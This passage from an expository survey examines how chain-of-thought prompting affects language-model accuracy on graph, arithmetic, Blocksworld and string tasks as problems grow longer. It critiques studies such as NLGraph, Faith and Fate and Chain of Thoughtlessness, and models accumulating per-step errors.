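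On Hamilton path and bipartite matching, adding solved examples to the prompt lowered accuracy by 1.00 to 10.48 points compared with zero-shot prompting. On Hamilton path, zero-shot prompting beat every other method, including chain of thought, which scored 40.0% on easy graphs and 8.0% on hard ones. The hard score is so close to zero that differences there are weak evidence. But zero-shot accuracy on easy graphs must have been above 40%, so the harm from examples is not a floor effect.

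When Wang and colleagues added more examples to the Hamilton path prompts, accuracy showed no upward trend and stayed below zero-shot accuracy at both difficulty levels. On the cycle task, they also tried using written solutions to medium and hard problems as examples. Accuracy fell as the examples got harder, which is evidence against the idea that the model struggled on large graphs only because its examples were small.

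Their explanation is that models can't learn from examples when a problem takes hundreds of steps, and that the examples may distract them. But the easy Hamilton graphs have at most 10 nodes, so a lucky first attempt can solve one in 10 moves or fewer. Whether written steps help on this task also depends on the model. With code-davinci-002, written steps raised accuracy from 36.7% to 50.0% on easy graphs and from 7.0% to 12.0% on hard ones, compared with few-shot prompting.

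### Difficulty or search

Written steps helped a lot on one task from the paper's list of complex problems, simulating a graph neural network. A graph neural network is a program that learns from graphs by passing numbers along their edges. In NLGraph's version, each node holds a pair of numbers, and the model has to replace every pair with the sum of the neighbors' pairs. If a node has two neighbors holding (1, 2) and (0, 3), its new pair is (1, 5). Zero-shot, few-shot and zero-shot CoT prompts all scored 0%. A single example with written steps raised accuracy to 31%, and partial credit rose from 20.0% with few-shot prompting to 64.6%.

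Written steps helped more on this task than on maximum flow, though both are complex, so complexity alone doesn't explain when they help. This task involves a lot of arithmetic, but the model never has to choose what to do next. It looks up a node's neighbors, adds their numbers and moves on, much as it would with the digits of a long sum or the letters of a list of words. In a Hamilton path problem, a wrong choice early on can make it impossible to complete the path. This suggests that written steps help less when a problem requires search, which means trying alternatives and backing out of the bad ones.

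Two of NLGraph's results don't fit that pattern. Topological sort needs no search, because any node whose predecessors are all in place can come next, but writing out steps didn't help. Writing out steps did raise scores by 32.8 points on easy shortest-path problems, which require comparing alternatives.

How much of the problem each step depends on may better explain where the gains shrank. To update one node in the graph neural network task, the model needs only that node's neighbors, and a mistake there doesn't affect the other nodes. To pick the next node in a topological sort, it has to check every remaining rule against all the nodes it has already placed. In one of the printed examples, GPT-3.5-turbo placed node 2 before node 5 although a rule required the opposite order and its own output referred to that rule.

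Later experiments by Rameshkumar and colleagues suggest that models also make errors unrelated to search. They gave newer models graphs that were a single chain, where each node leads to exactly one other. The models did much better than on graphs with two branches, but accuracy still fell quickly on long chains. When the prompt listed the links in the order of travel, all the models were nearly perfect. Finding the right link in a shuffled list seems to cause errors by itself, and branching adds more. These tests didn't compare prompts, so they help explain why models fail but only indirectly why a prompting gain shrinks.

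### Chains and cliques

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes answered connectivity questions without looking for a path. A node with many edges appears often in the prompt and is also more likely to be connected to any other node, so a model could do well by counting mentions. They built two sets of 120 problems to test for this. In the chain set, the two nodes in the question are at opposite ends of a chain, so they rarely appear in the prompt, but the answer is always yes. In the clique set, the two nodes are in separate, densely linked groups, so they appear often, but the answer is always no.

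| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chains (always yes) | Cliques (always no) | Mean of chains and cliques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.7% | 51.7% | 60.8% | 56.3% |
| Few-shot | 83.3% | 45.0% | 73.3% | 59.2% |
| Few-shot CoT | 85.3% | 40.8% | 85.0% | 62.9% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 66.0% | 92.5% | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| CoT with self-consistency | 82.7% | 44.2% | 83.3% | 63.8% |

On chains, few-shot CoT lost 44.5 points and zero-shot CoT gained 26.5. This contrast is probably due in part to bias toward one answer. Always answering yes would score 100% on chains and 0% on cliques. Zero-shot CoT leaned toward yes and got nearly half the cliques wrong, while few-shot CoT leaned toward no. Averaging the scores on the two sets removes much of this bias, and zero-shot CoT is still ahead by almost 10 points, although it was the worst method on ordinary graphs.

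The clique results modestly support the idea that the model was counting mentions, since accuracy there fell by 13.8 points with zero-shot prompting and 10.0 with few-shot prompting. It fell by only 0.3 with few-shot CoT, so frequent mentions didn't mislead the model under that prompt. The chain results are harder to interpret because chains also have much longer routes than ordinary NLGraph graphs. A model that searched for a path, made a mistake along the way and answered no would get the same low score as one that counted mentions.

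### Build-a-Graph and Algorithmic prompting

Wang and colleagues proposed two additions to chain-of-thought prompts. Build-a-Graph prompting inserts the sentence "Let's construct a graph with the nodes and edges first." Algorithmic prompting puts a description of a suitable algorithm before the examples. For shortest-path problems, it describes depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes and then backs up.

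| Prompt | Cycle, easy / medium / hard | Shortest path, easy / hard | Hamilton path, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot CoT | 84.7% / 63.3% / 53.3% | 63.9% / 29.5% | 40.0% / 8.0% |
| With Build-a-Graph | 86.0% / 69.3% / 62.0% | 67.8% / 33.5% | 38.7% / 6.0% |
| With Algorithmic | 77.3% / 74.0% / 64.0% | 63.9% / 28.0% | 36.7% / 7.5% |

The paper reports improvements of "3.07% to 16.85%" on the first two tasks. These are relative increases; the largest, from 63.3% to 74.0% on medium cycle graphs, is 10.7 percentage points. Neither addition helped on Hamilton path.

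On the cycle task, Build-a-Graph and Algorithmic prompting both helped more on larger graphs, contrary to the paper's general conclusion. But most of that improvement only recovered accuracy lost by having the model write out its steps. Few-shot prompting without reasoning scored 70.0% on medium graphs and 61.0% on hard ones. Build-a-Graph scored about the same, and Algorithmic prompting scored 3 to 4 points higher.

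It isn't clear that the content of the added sentences mattered on shortest path. Wang and colleagues replaced each added passage with a row of dots of the same length. Dots in place of Build-a-Graph scored 65.0% and 29.0%, a little below the real sentence. Dots in place of the algorithm scored 66.7% and 31.0%, better than the algorithm itself. "Let's think step by step" scored 66.2% and 32.5%, within two points of Build-a-Graph at both levels. Algorithmic prompting here is much weaker than the method of the same name that Zhou, Nova and colleagues used for addition. Their prompt showed every step of the procedure worked out on actual numbers, whereas this one only describes a procedure in general terms.

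### The same prompts on a newer model

The main findings come from text-davinci-003, and code-davinci-002 gave different results on several tasks, so it matters whether the findings hold for later models. Li and Cui repeated NLGraph's few-shot and chain-of-thought set-ups with GPT-4.1-mini on new graphs of up to 100 nodes. For shortest path and connectivity, they chose pairs of nodes relatively far apart, which partly avoids the problem with short routes.

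| Nodes (GPT-4.1-mini) | Shortest path, few-shot → CoT | Gain | Connectivity, few-shot → CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 88.7% → 89.0% | 0.3 | 99.8% → 100% | 0.2 |
| 20–40 | 58.3% → 57.3% | −1.0 | 99.5% → 99.7% | 0.2 |
| 40–60 | 27.0% → 27.6% | 0.6 | 72.5% → 72.3% | −0.2 |
| 60–80 | 18.7% → 16.0% | −2.7 | 74.0% → 70.5% | −3.5 |
| 80–100 | 16.0% → 18.0% | 2.0 | 69.5% → 66.0% | −3.5 |

Accuracy on shortest path fell sharply as the graphs grew, but the gain from chain-of-thought didn't shrink, because there was hardly any to begin with. On cycle detection with more than 40 nodes, both prompts scored about 50%, and the model answered yes to most questions. GPT-4.1-mini showed nothing like the 32.8-point gain that text-davinci-003 showed on small shortest-path problems, even at sizes where it had room to improve by 11 points or more. This is probably because newer chat models often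 write out their reasoning even when the examples contain only answers, in which case the few-shot condition is no longer a direct-answer baseline.

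## 2023 to 2024: procedures shown on small problems and tested on larger ones

NLGraph's shortest-path examples listed every path, which is a poor procedure for a large graph, so the prompt may partly explain why the gain shrank. Two later studies used procedures whose steps stay manageable as problems grow. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used stacking blocks. In both, written steps helped on small problems, but the benefit faded on larger ones. Both papers concluded that models copy patterns instead of learning the procedure, but falling accuracy alone is not enough to support that claim.

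### Multiplication, logic puzzles and choosing numbers

Dziri and colleagues multiplied numbers of up to five digits. Their logic puzzles describe a row of houses whose owners have different names, pets, cars and so on, and the model has to work out from clues who has what. The third task is to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two of them are neighbors. For 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. Dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller problems, solves this by working backward through the list. If aᵢ is the number at position i and dpᵢ is the best sum available from that position onward, then

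dpᵢ = max(dpᵢ₊₁, aᵢ + dpᵢ₊₂, 0)

In the example, the best sums from the last position to the first are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8.

The researchers drew each solution as a computation graph so that they could compare problems by more than their length. Every value is a node, with arrows from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the graph contains 7 × 9 = 63, the written digit 3, the carry 6, the sum 7 × 4 + 6 = 34 and finally 343. The graph's depth is its longest chain of steps. Listing the nodes in order gives a written solution, called a scratchpad in the paper, that serves as a chain of thought.

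Without examples, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports that GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit multiplications right. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4's score fell from 100% with two houses and two attributes to 10% with four of each and 0% with five of each.

Examples containing only answers barely helped with multiplication or choosing numbers, and didn't help with the puzzles at all. Examples with written steps raised GPT-4's accuracy on all three tasks at most problem sizes, but Dziri and colleagues report that this gain fell to zero as the problems grew. This is partly a floor effect, since accuracy with written steps also fell to zero.

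They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, including products of two three-digit numbers and of a four-digit and a two-digit number. The model was almost perfect on new problems of those sizes. It scored 2% on four-digit by three-digit products, according to Quanta Magazine. Training on written steps instead of bare answers also led to near-perfect accuracy inside the range of training sizes and failure outside it. Training on bare answers for 420,000 steps, which cost $50,000, didn't help with larger problems either.

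The training method may be part of the problem. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes later experiments in which models with 2 to 12 layers scored below 1% on multiplying two four-digit numbers after standard fine-tuning. The researchers found that training settled on a "local optimum", a solution that small adjustments don't improve.

### Evidence that models match fragments

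Dziri and colleagues argued that the models were matching fragments of calculations seen in training. For each value in a fine-tuned model's solution, they counted how often the whole calculation leading up to it appeared in the training data. The counts were considerably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This correlation fits their argument, but common fragments may also be easier for other reasons.

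They also looked at which digits the models got right when the full product was wrong. Models often got the first and last digits right, with or without written steps. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and knowing the first digits of the two numbers removes about 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. Getting the last digit right is poor evidence that a model used a shortcut, because long multiplication computes that digit the same way. Getting the first digit right is better evidence, because long multiplication reaches it last, after all the carries.

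The strongest evidence against the idea that the model was following the procedure comes from multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size absent from the scratchpad training data. Of the correct final answers, 82.3% came with at least one mistake in the written steps. If the model had been computing its answer from those steps, most such mistakes would have made the answer wrong.

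### Stacking blocks

Blocksworld is a standard test for planning programs. Lettered blocks sit on a table, some stacked on others, and the task is to rearrange them into a given configuration by moving one block at a time. Picking a block up and putting it down count as separate actions. A program can check a plan by carrying out the actions in order.

Stechly and colleagues concentrated on the easiest kind of problem, which they call table-to-stack. Every block starts on the table, and the goal is one stack in a stated order. This requires no search, because the model only has to find the bottom block and then repeatedly pick up the next one and place it on top. A stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, which is 4 for three blocks and 38 for twenty.

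The stacks in the examples were two or three blocks high, and the test stacks ranged from 3 to 20. The researchers compared prompts of increasing specificity on 261 such problems:

| Prompt | What it contains | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The problem only | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Zero-shot CoT | "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Few-shot, general | Blocksworld problems of any kind, with plans | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
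| Progression proof | The state before and after each action, and why the action is allowed | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Universal algorithm | Unstack everything onto the table, then build the goal | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Few-shot, specific | Table-to-stack problems, with plans | 18.0% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| Stacking prompt | Table-to-stack problems, with the stacking procedure written out | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

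GPT-4's rise from 3.8% to 59.3% came from both the examples and the written steps in them. The steps alone added 50.5 points for GPT-4, 22.6 for GPT-4-Turbo and 8.8 for Claude 3 Opus, compared with examples of the same kind that contained only plans.

Stechly and colleagues wrote that "only the most specific and least applicable prompt" came anywhere near GPT-4's improvement, but their table doesn't really support this. The universal algorithm applies to every Blocksworld problem, yet it came within 8 points of the stacking prompt for GPT-4 and within 4 for GPT-4-Turbo, and it did better than the stacking prompt for Claude 3 Opus. Unlike the others, the successful prompts spell out how to choose the next action. The progression proof explains why each action is allowed but gives no rule for choosing it.

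The evidence on size is stronger. Accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew. The percentages in the table are averages over all heights, so they would have been higher if the test had stopped at 10 blocks. If the researchers spread the problems evenly, each height had only about 14 or 15, which is too few to make the score at any one height reliable but doesn't put the overall decline in doubt.

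A parallel test tried each prompt on the full range of problems its procedure was meant to cover. For the universal algorithm, this included problems in which blocks started in stacks. Chain-of-thought prompting made a meaningful difference only for the narrowest class, in which the goal was always an alphabetical stack such as A, B, C. To solve those problems, the model only had to continue the alphabet until it ran out of blocks.

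### Longer coin flips, words and sums

Stechly and colleagues then extended two tasks from the original chain-of-thought paper, the coin flip and last-letter concatenation, to much longer problems. They added a third in which the model simplifies nested expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), with every intermediate result between 1 and 9. They tested GPT-4-Turbo on 40 problems of each length.

| Task (GPT-4-Turbo) | Lengths | Zero-shot | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot CoT |
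|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1–28 people | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Last letters | 1–20 words | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| Arithmetic | 1–29 operations | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| Arithmetic, told that all results have one digit | 1–29 operations | 45.6% | 42.8% | 69.3% |

On the coin flip task, the model made no mistakes with the original prompt on problems with up to four people, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 people. In 2022, LaMDA and PaLM were already losing accuracy with three and four people. On the other two tasks, written steps helped with short problems, but the benefit shrank quickly as problems got longer.

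Solved examples helped little. On the first three rows, "Let's think step by step" did about as well as worked examples or better. When the examples contained incorrect reasoning, the model still scored 96.8% on the coin flip and 48.2% on last letters. It evidently wasn't learning these procedures from the prompt, but it may have already known them and used the examples only as a cue. On addition in 2022, by contrast, code-davinci-002 fell to nearly 0% when every step of its very detailed examples was wrong.

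On long lists of words, few-shot CoT did no better than direct answering under exact match. Its answers did need fewer single-letter changes to match the correct string, and they contained the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues took this as a sign that the written steps had changed only the style of the output. The same result would also be expected if the model read each letter correctly but made mistakes joining them, as the models in the least-to-most experiments did.

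### Copying a pattern or slipping on a step

Both papers favor the explanation that a solved example gives the model a pattern to reproduce. The pattern fits new problems that closely resemble the example, but it fits less well as problems get longer or change in kind. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, found something similar in a text game about household chores. Replacing the useful reasoning in the examples with filler such as "Take a deep breath" made little difference, but performance fell sharply when the examples showed a slightly different chore, such as moving one object when the test required moving two.

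But a model that had learned the stacking procedure perfectly and occasionally made mistakes carrying it out would also do worse on taller stacks. If it got each action right 98% of the time, it would complete 92% of three-block stacks and 46% of twenty-block stacks. We can't tell from a falling curve alone which kind of model produced it.

Stechly and colleagues checked whether models were making basic calculation mistakes in their arithmetic task. All five models they tested, including GPT-4-Turbo, correctly answered all 118 one-digit calculations that have a permitted one-digit result. The researchers concluded that accumulating errors could not explain the failures. The test is too narrow to support that conclusion, because each step also requires finding the innermost brackets and copying the rest of the expression correctly. In the 2022 addition experiments, code-davinci-002 always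 added two digits correctly but still made copying errors.

Checking individual steps would better distinguish the two explanations. If a model makes errors at random, its fifth action should be right as often in a 20-block problem as in a 6-block one. If it is applying a short pattern to a long problem, its early actions should be less accurate too. Anil and colleagues saw such early mistakes in fine-tuned models, but traced them to distraction by irrelevant digits. That suggests a third explanation, that the model follows the right procedure but each step gets harder as the input grows.

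Dziri and colleagues did examine individual steps, and found that values computed correctly from wrong inputs usually outnumbered values computed wrongly from right inputs. They took this to mean that models can perform single steps but fail to combine them. However, one early mistake makes everything that depends on it wrong, so a model that made rare, random errors would produce the same imbalance.

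Another approach is to hold the number of steps fixed and change how closely the problem resembles the examples. Alphabetical and arbitrary stacks of the same height take the same number of actions, so the better results on alphabetical ones suggest that the model is copying the examples. But alphabetical order also spares the model from looking up the next block in the goal, which could explain part of the difference. Using 10-block stacks as examples would also be a useful test, because it should move the point at which accuracy drops if the model is copying, but leave the error rate unchanged if the errors are random slips.

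Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several sampled solutions, also offers some evidence about whether the errors are random slips. If they are, voting should raise accuracy, because a table-to-stack problem has only one shortest plan. When Stechly and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem with the stacking prompt, accuracy rose slightly for Claude 3 Opus, from 24.5% to 26.4%, but fell for GPT-4-Turbo, from 40.6% to 24.5%. For most problems, all five responses were different. The GPT-4-Turbo result is evidence against simple random slips, unless sampling at a higher temperature itself caused many of the errors.

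### A test on models trained from scratch

The training data of commercial models is secret, so researchers can't tell how closely a test question resembles it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own models on an artificial task. The models transformed short strings of letters using two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. A problem requires several operations in a row, and the model writes the string after each one.

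The models scored 100% on combinations of operations that had appeared in training. When trained on three of the four possible two-step combinations and tested on the fourth, they scored 0.01%, although they had seen both of its operations. In these tests they always got the intermediate step right but almost always got the final answer wrong, apparently because they finished the problem as if it were one of the combinations from training.

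Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and they tended to add or remove letters to get back to four. Further training very quickly fixed the failure on new combinations, even when examples of them made up only about 0.015% of the data.

These results show that a model can write plausible steps without having learned a general procedure. But the training data did little to favor a general procedure over a narrower one. If every string has four letters, "write four letters" fits the data as well as "write as many letters as the input has". Some of the other tests used an operation that was missing from the training data, and a score of 0% there means little because the model could not have learned what the operation did. The experiment also trained models on written steps instead of showing them a few examples in a prompt, so it supports the copying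 explanation for few-shot prompting only by analogy.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post replying to the paper, Goedecke objected that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. The revised paper partly answers this. It includes models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch and reports similar trends after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Goedecke also argued that applying fixed operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing course. That is a fair objection to the paper's broad claims about reasoning, but it matters less for algorithmic tasks, where the model often has to follow a fixed procedure. Goedecke's third objection was that the paper never compares models with people, who also do worse on unfamiliar problems.

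### Blocksworld in 2025 and 2026

Newer models solve Blocksworld problems far larger than those GPT-4 failed on. The change began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of 600 problems with three to five blocks, but its accuracy fell quickly on a harder set of 110. It solved 52.8% of the small problems when misleading names disguised the blocks and actions. In *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), earlier models solved a smaller share of problems as the number of blocks rose from 8 to 20, even with many solved examples in the prompt.

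Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested language models on 45 new problems with up to 477 blocks. They also made a disguised version of the problems by replacing every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a program checked each plan. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program, won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

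| Model | Blocksworld problems solved, out of 45 | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 |

The prompt's two solved examples came from other planning tasks, so the models had no Blocksworld solution to copy. In Gemini's reasoning, Corrêa and colleagues often found the strategy of unstacking everything and then building the goal, which is the universal algorithm that Stechly and colleagues had to write into their prompt in 2024. The newer models had presumably learned it in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro also consistently recognized disguised Blocksworld from the structure of the rules, so random names don't fully remove the help it gets from familiarity.

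Small problems no longer distinguish the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without added planning software, averages 97% on four sets of problems, including a disguised Blocksworld.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, studied how Gemini 3 Pro solves large block-stacking problems. Their prompt had a single example with four blocks, but the model still found shortest plans for some problems that required digging more than 100 blocks out of different stacks and assembling them into a tower. Its successful solutions used about 47 reasoning tokens per action, regardless of plan length. Bohnet and colleagues took this steady rate as evidence that the model works through the problem one step at a time. Summaries of its reasoning show it listing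 the blocks above each target and planning to remove them in order.

They also rewrote the problems as abstract operations on a graph, without mentioning blocks or stacks. Gemini 3 Pro still solved large problems, but in the series that increased the number of target blocks, it began to fail at around 90 targets and failed consistently after 150. In both versions, failures were abrupt and often followed unusually long reasoning, which suggests a limit on how much the model can work through in one attempt.

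These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only reproduce a pattern at roughly the size of its examples. They don't show that the example taught the procedure, however, and Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out "repetitive pattern application". In a variation on their task, each stack held two target blocks instead of one, so the order of removal mattered more. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of these problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. It seems to have a reliable procedure for moving blocks out of the way, and to keep using it when a better plan would take the interaction between targets into account.

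## Explanation from errors that build up over many steps

Occasional errors in following a correct procedure lower accuracy on long problems. They can also make the gain from prompting grow at first and then shrink as problems get longer, even if the model's accuracy on each step stays the same.

### Growing and shrinking gains from one curve

Suppose a problem takes n steps, and each step uses the result of the one before. With written steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, provided the earlier steps are right, and it never repairs a mistake. The probability that the whole chain is right is

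p × p × … × p = p^n

A model that answers directly has to do the same work internally, without writing anything down. Suppose it does so less reliably, with probability r per step. The prompting gain is then

G(n) = p^n − r^n

The table uses the invented values p = 0.98 and r = 0.70.

| Steps | Direct answer | With written steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 98.0% | 28.0 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 96.0% | 47.0 |
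| 5 | 16.8% | 90.4% | 73.6 |
| 9 | 4.0% | 83.4% | 79.3 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 66.8% | 66.7 |
| 50 | 0.0% | 36.4% | 36.4 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 13.3% | 13.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.8 |

The gain peaks where one more step would cost both methods the same amount of accuracy, at

n = ln(ln r / ln p) / ln(p / r)

which is about 8.5 here. So tests of one to nine steps would show a growing gain, and tests of 9 to 200 steps a shrinking one. This matches the history fairly well, since the word problems of 2022 took a handful of steps, while a 20-block stack takes 38 actions. As a ratio, accuracy with written steps is 1.4^n times direct accuracy, so on that measure the benefit never stops growing.

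Accuracy with written steps falls to half at

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error, its chance of completing a task without error falls to 50% at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. This is about 34 steps for p = 0.98, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress, because a barely visible improvement in accuracy on one step can add hundreds of steps to what a model can complete.

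Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 in the table would raise the gain at 50 steps from 36 points to 60 but move the peak only from 9 steps to 10. The peak moves further when direct answers improve. With r at 0.90 instead of 0.70 and p still at 0.98, the gain peaks at 19 steps and reaches only 55 points.

### Checking the assumptions

The last-letter experiments of 2022 offer a rough test of whether p is constant. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 84.2% of four-word lists, which implies an accuracy of 95.8% per word. At that rate it should have solved 60% of the 12-word lists, but it solved 31.8%, which implies only 90.9% per word. Least-to-most prompting came closer to the constant-p prediction, solving 74.0% of 12-word lists against a predicted 83%. So errors built up, but each word also became harder in a longer list, especially when the model had to join all the letters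 at once.

Errors may also not be independent. Suppose the model makes no errors on half of the problems and has p = 0.96 on the other half. The average is still 0.98, but accuracy at 50 steps would be 56% instead of 36%, because the model still solves all of the easy half. Differences between problems make accuracy fall more slowly than p^n, so the faster fall on last letters is better evidence that the steps themselves got harder.

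Accuracy also falls more slowly when a model corrects its own mistakes. A model that makes mistakes on 2% of steps but corrects half of them has an effective per-step accuracy p of 0.99. Some mistakes don't affect the final answer, as Dziri and colleagues found in multiplication.

The basic model doesn't explain two of the earlier findings. The first is the negative gain, which the model can't produce as long as p is larger than r. The second is the large drop in accuracy with written steps on NLGraph's shortest-path problems. Few-shot accuracy on these problems fell only from 31.1% to 26.0%, which in the model corresponds to about 15% more steps. That increase would have lowered accuracy with written steps from 63.9% to about 60%, but accuracy actually fell to 29.5%. Both findings become possible if writing out a solution takes many more steps than answering directly, as it does when the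 examples list every path.

### Models given the plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which a model's errors can only come from carrying out the steps. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model doesn't have to plan, because the user chooses each word, or recall anything from training, because the prompt contains the numbers.

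The first test covered open models with 4 to 32 billion weights from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and didn't let them write any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, so its accuracy per turn must have averaged 95.5% or lower. At a constant 99%, about half of the runs would still have been free of mistakes at turn 69.

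The models Sinha and colleagues tested were nearly perfect over long conversations when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They got slowly worse when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up the numbers. Stechly and colleagues had ruled out accumulating errors as an explanation because their models got every one-digit calculation right, but Sinha and colleagues show that a model can do each part of a step reliably and still be unreliable at the whole step.

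Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They call this further drop self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

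Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Self-conditioning can't explain why the first error comes so early, because the context contains no errors before then. The early failures must come from the growing context or from the difficulty of keeping track of the total. Self-conditioning makes recovery less likely, so it matters most on tasks where a model could otherwise correct its mistakes.

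In reasoning mode, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning rewards right answers over likely continuations, or because the set-up removed the reasoning from earlier turns. The models also didn't refer back to their earlier answers. The result therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model is unaffected by its own mistakes within a single long chain, where they stay in its context.

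Chain-of-thought prompting didn't remove self-conditioning in Gemma3. Asking models to recheck the whole sum at every turn helped Gemma3 in the early turns but used up the context window sooner. It barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

In a second experiment, the user named many words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, none of the models tested got past six words, which corresponds to r of about 0.96 at most. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, which for GPT-5 corresponds to p of about 0.9999. If GPT-5's direct answers failed as early as those of the other models, its gain from reasoning would peak at about 98 points near 160 words, so a test that stopped at 100 words would show the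 gain only increasing. The gain would still be about 90 points at 1,000 words, and it would stay above 80 points from about 50 words to about 2,000.

A model could in principle learn to add a list in parallel instead of one number at a time. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. Without written steps, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

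They suggest that models fail on longer puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi for the same reason, since the models start out following a correct plan. Their own task can't settle this because it includes the plan.

### Fewer, larger steps

The basic model treats the number of steps as a fixed property of the problem, but a solution can also combine several steps into one. This leaves fewer chances to slip and makes each step harder. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, modeled the trade-off for a problem with T additions written out in N steps:

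A(N) = α [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]^N

T/C is the chance of picking out the wrong piece of the problem for the next step, where C is the largest problem size the model's training prepared it for. T/(NM) is the chance of getting that piece wrong, where M is the number of additions the model can handle in one step. The factor α doesn't depend on N. Accuracy first rises and then falls as N increases, with its peak at

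N* = T Z / (M (Z + 1)), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

and W₋₁ is a branch of the Lambert W function, the inverse of w × e^w. When T is small compared with C, this is roughly √(TC/2) / M. A problem with four times as many additions then needs about twice as many steps, each about twice as large, and a model that is twice as capable needs half as many steps.

The formula also limits how much prompting can help. If α is 1 and T/C is negligible, a one-step answer is right with probability 1 − T/M (or never, once T exceeds M), and splitting it into many steps can raise this to at most e^(−T/M). The largest possible gain grows until T equals M, where it is 37 points, and then shrinks. The p^n model gives the same pattern, but 37 points is too small, since GPT-3 gained 57.9 points on MultiArith in 2022. The assumption that a step's error rate is proportional to its size is probably too simple, and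 Wu and colleagues extend their result to other error functions.

Researchers tested this explanation by training small GPT-2 models on sums and controlling how many additions went into each step. On sums with 24 additions, one model scored 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Its accuracy per step was therefore about 99% with 5 or 12 steps, and slightly lower with 24. Making the steps smaller didn't make them more reliable, so the longer chains had more chances to fail.

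Small steps can still help. The very detailed addition prompt of Zhou, Nova and colleagues worked well because it made each step much more reliable than an ordinary worked example did.

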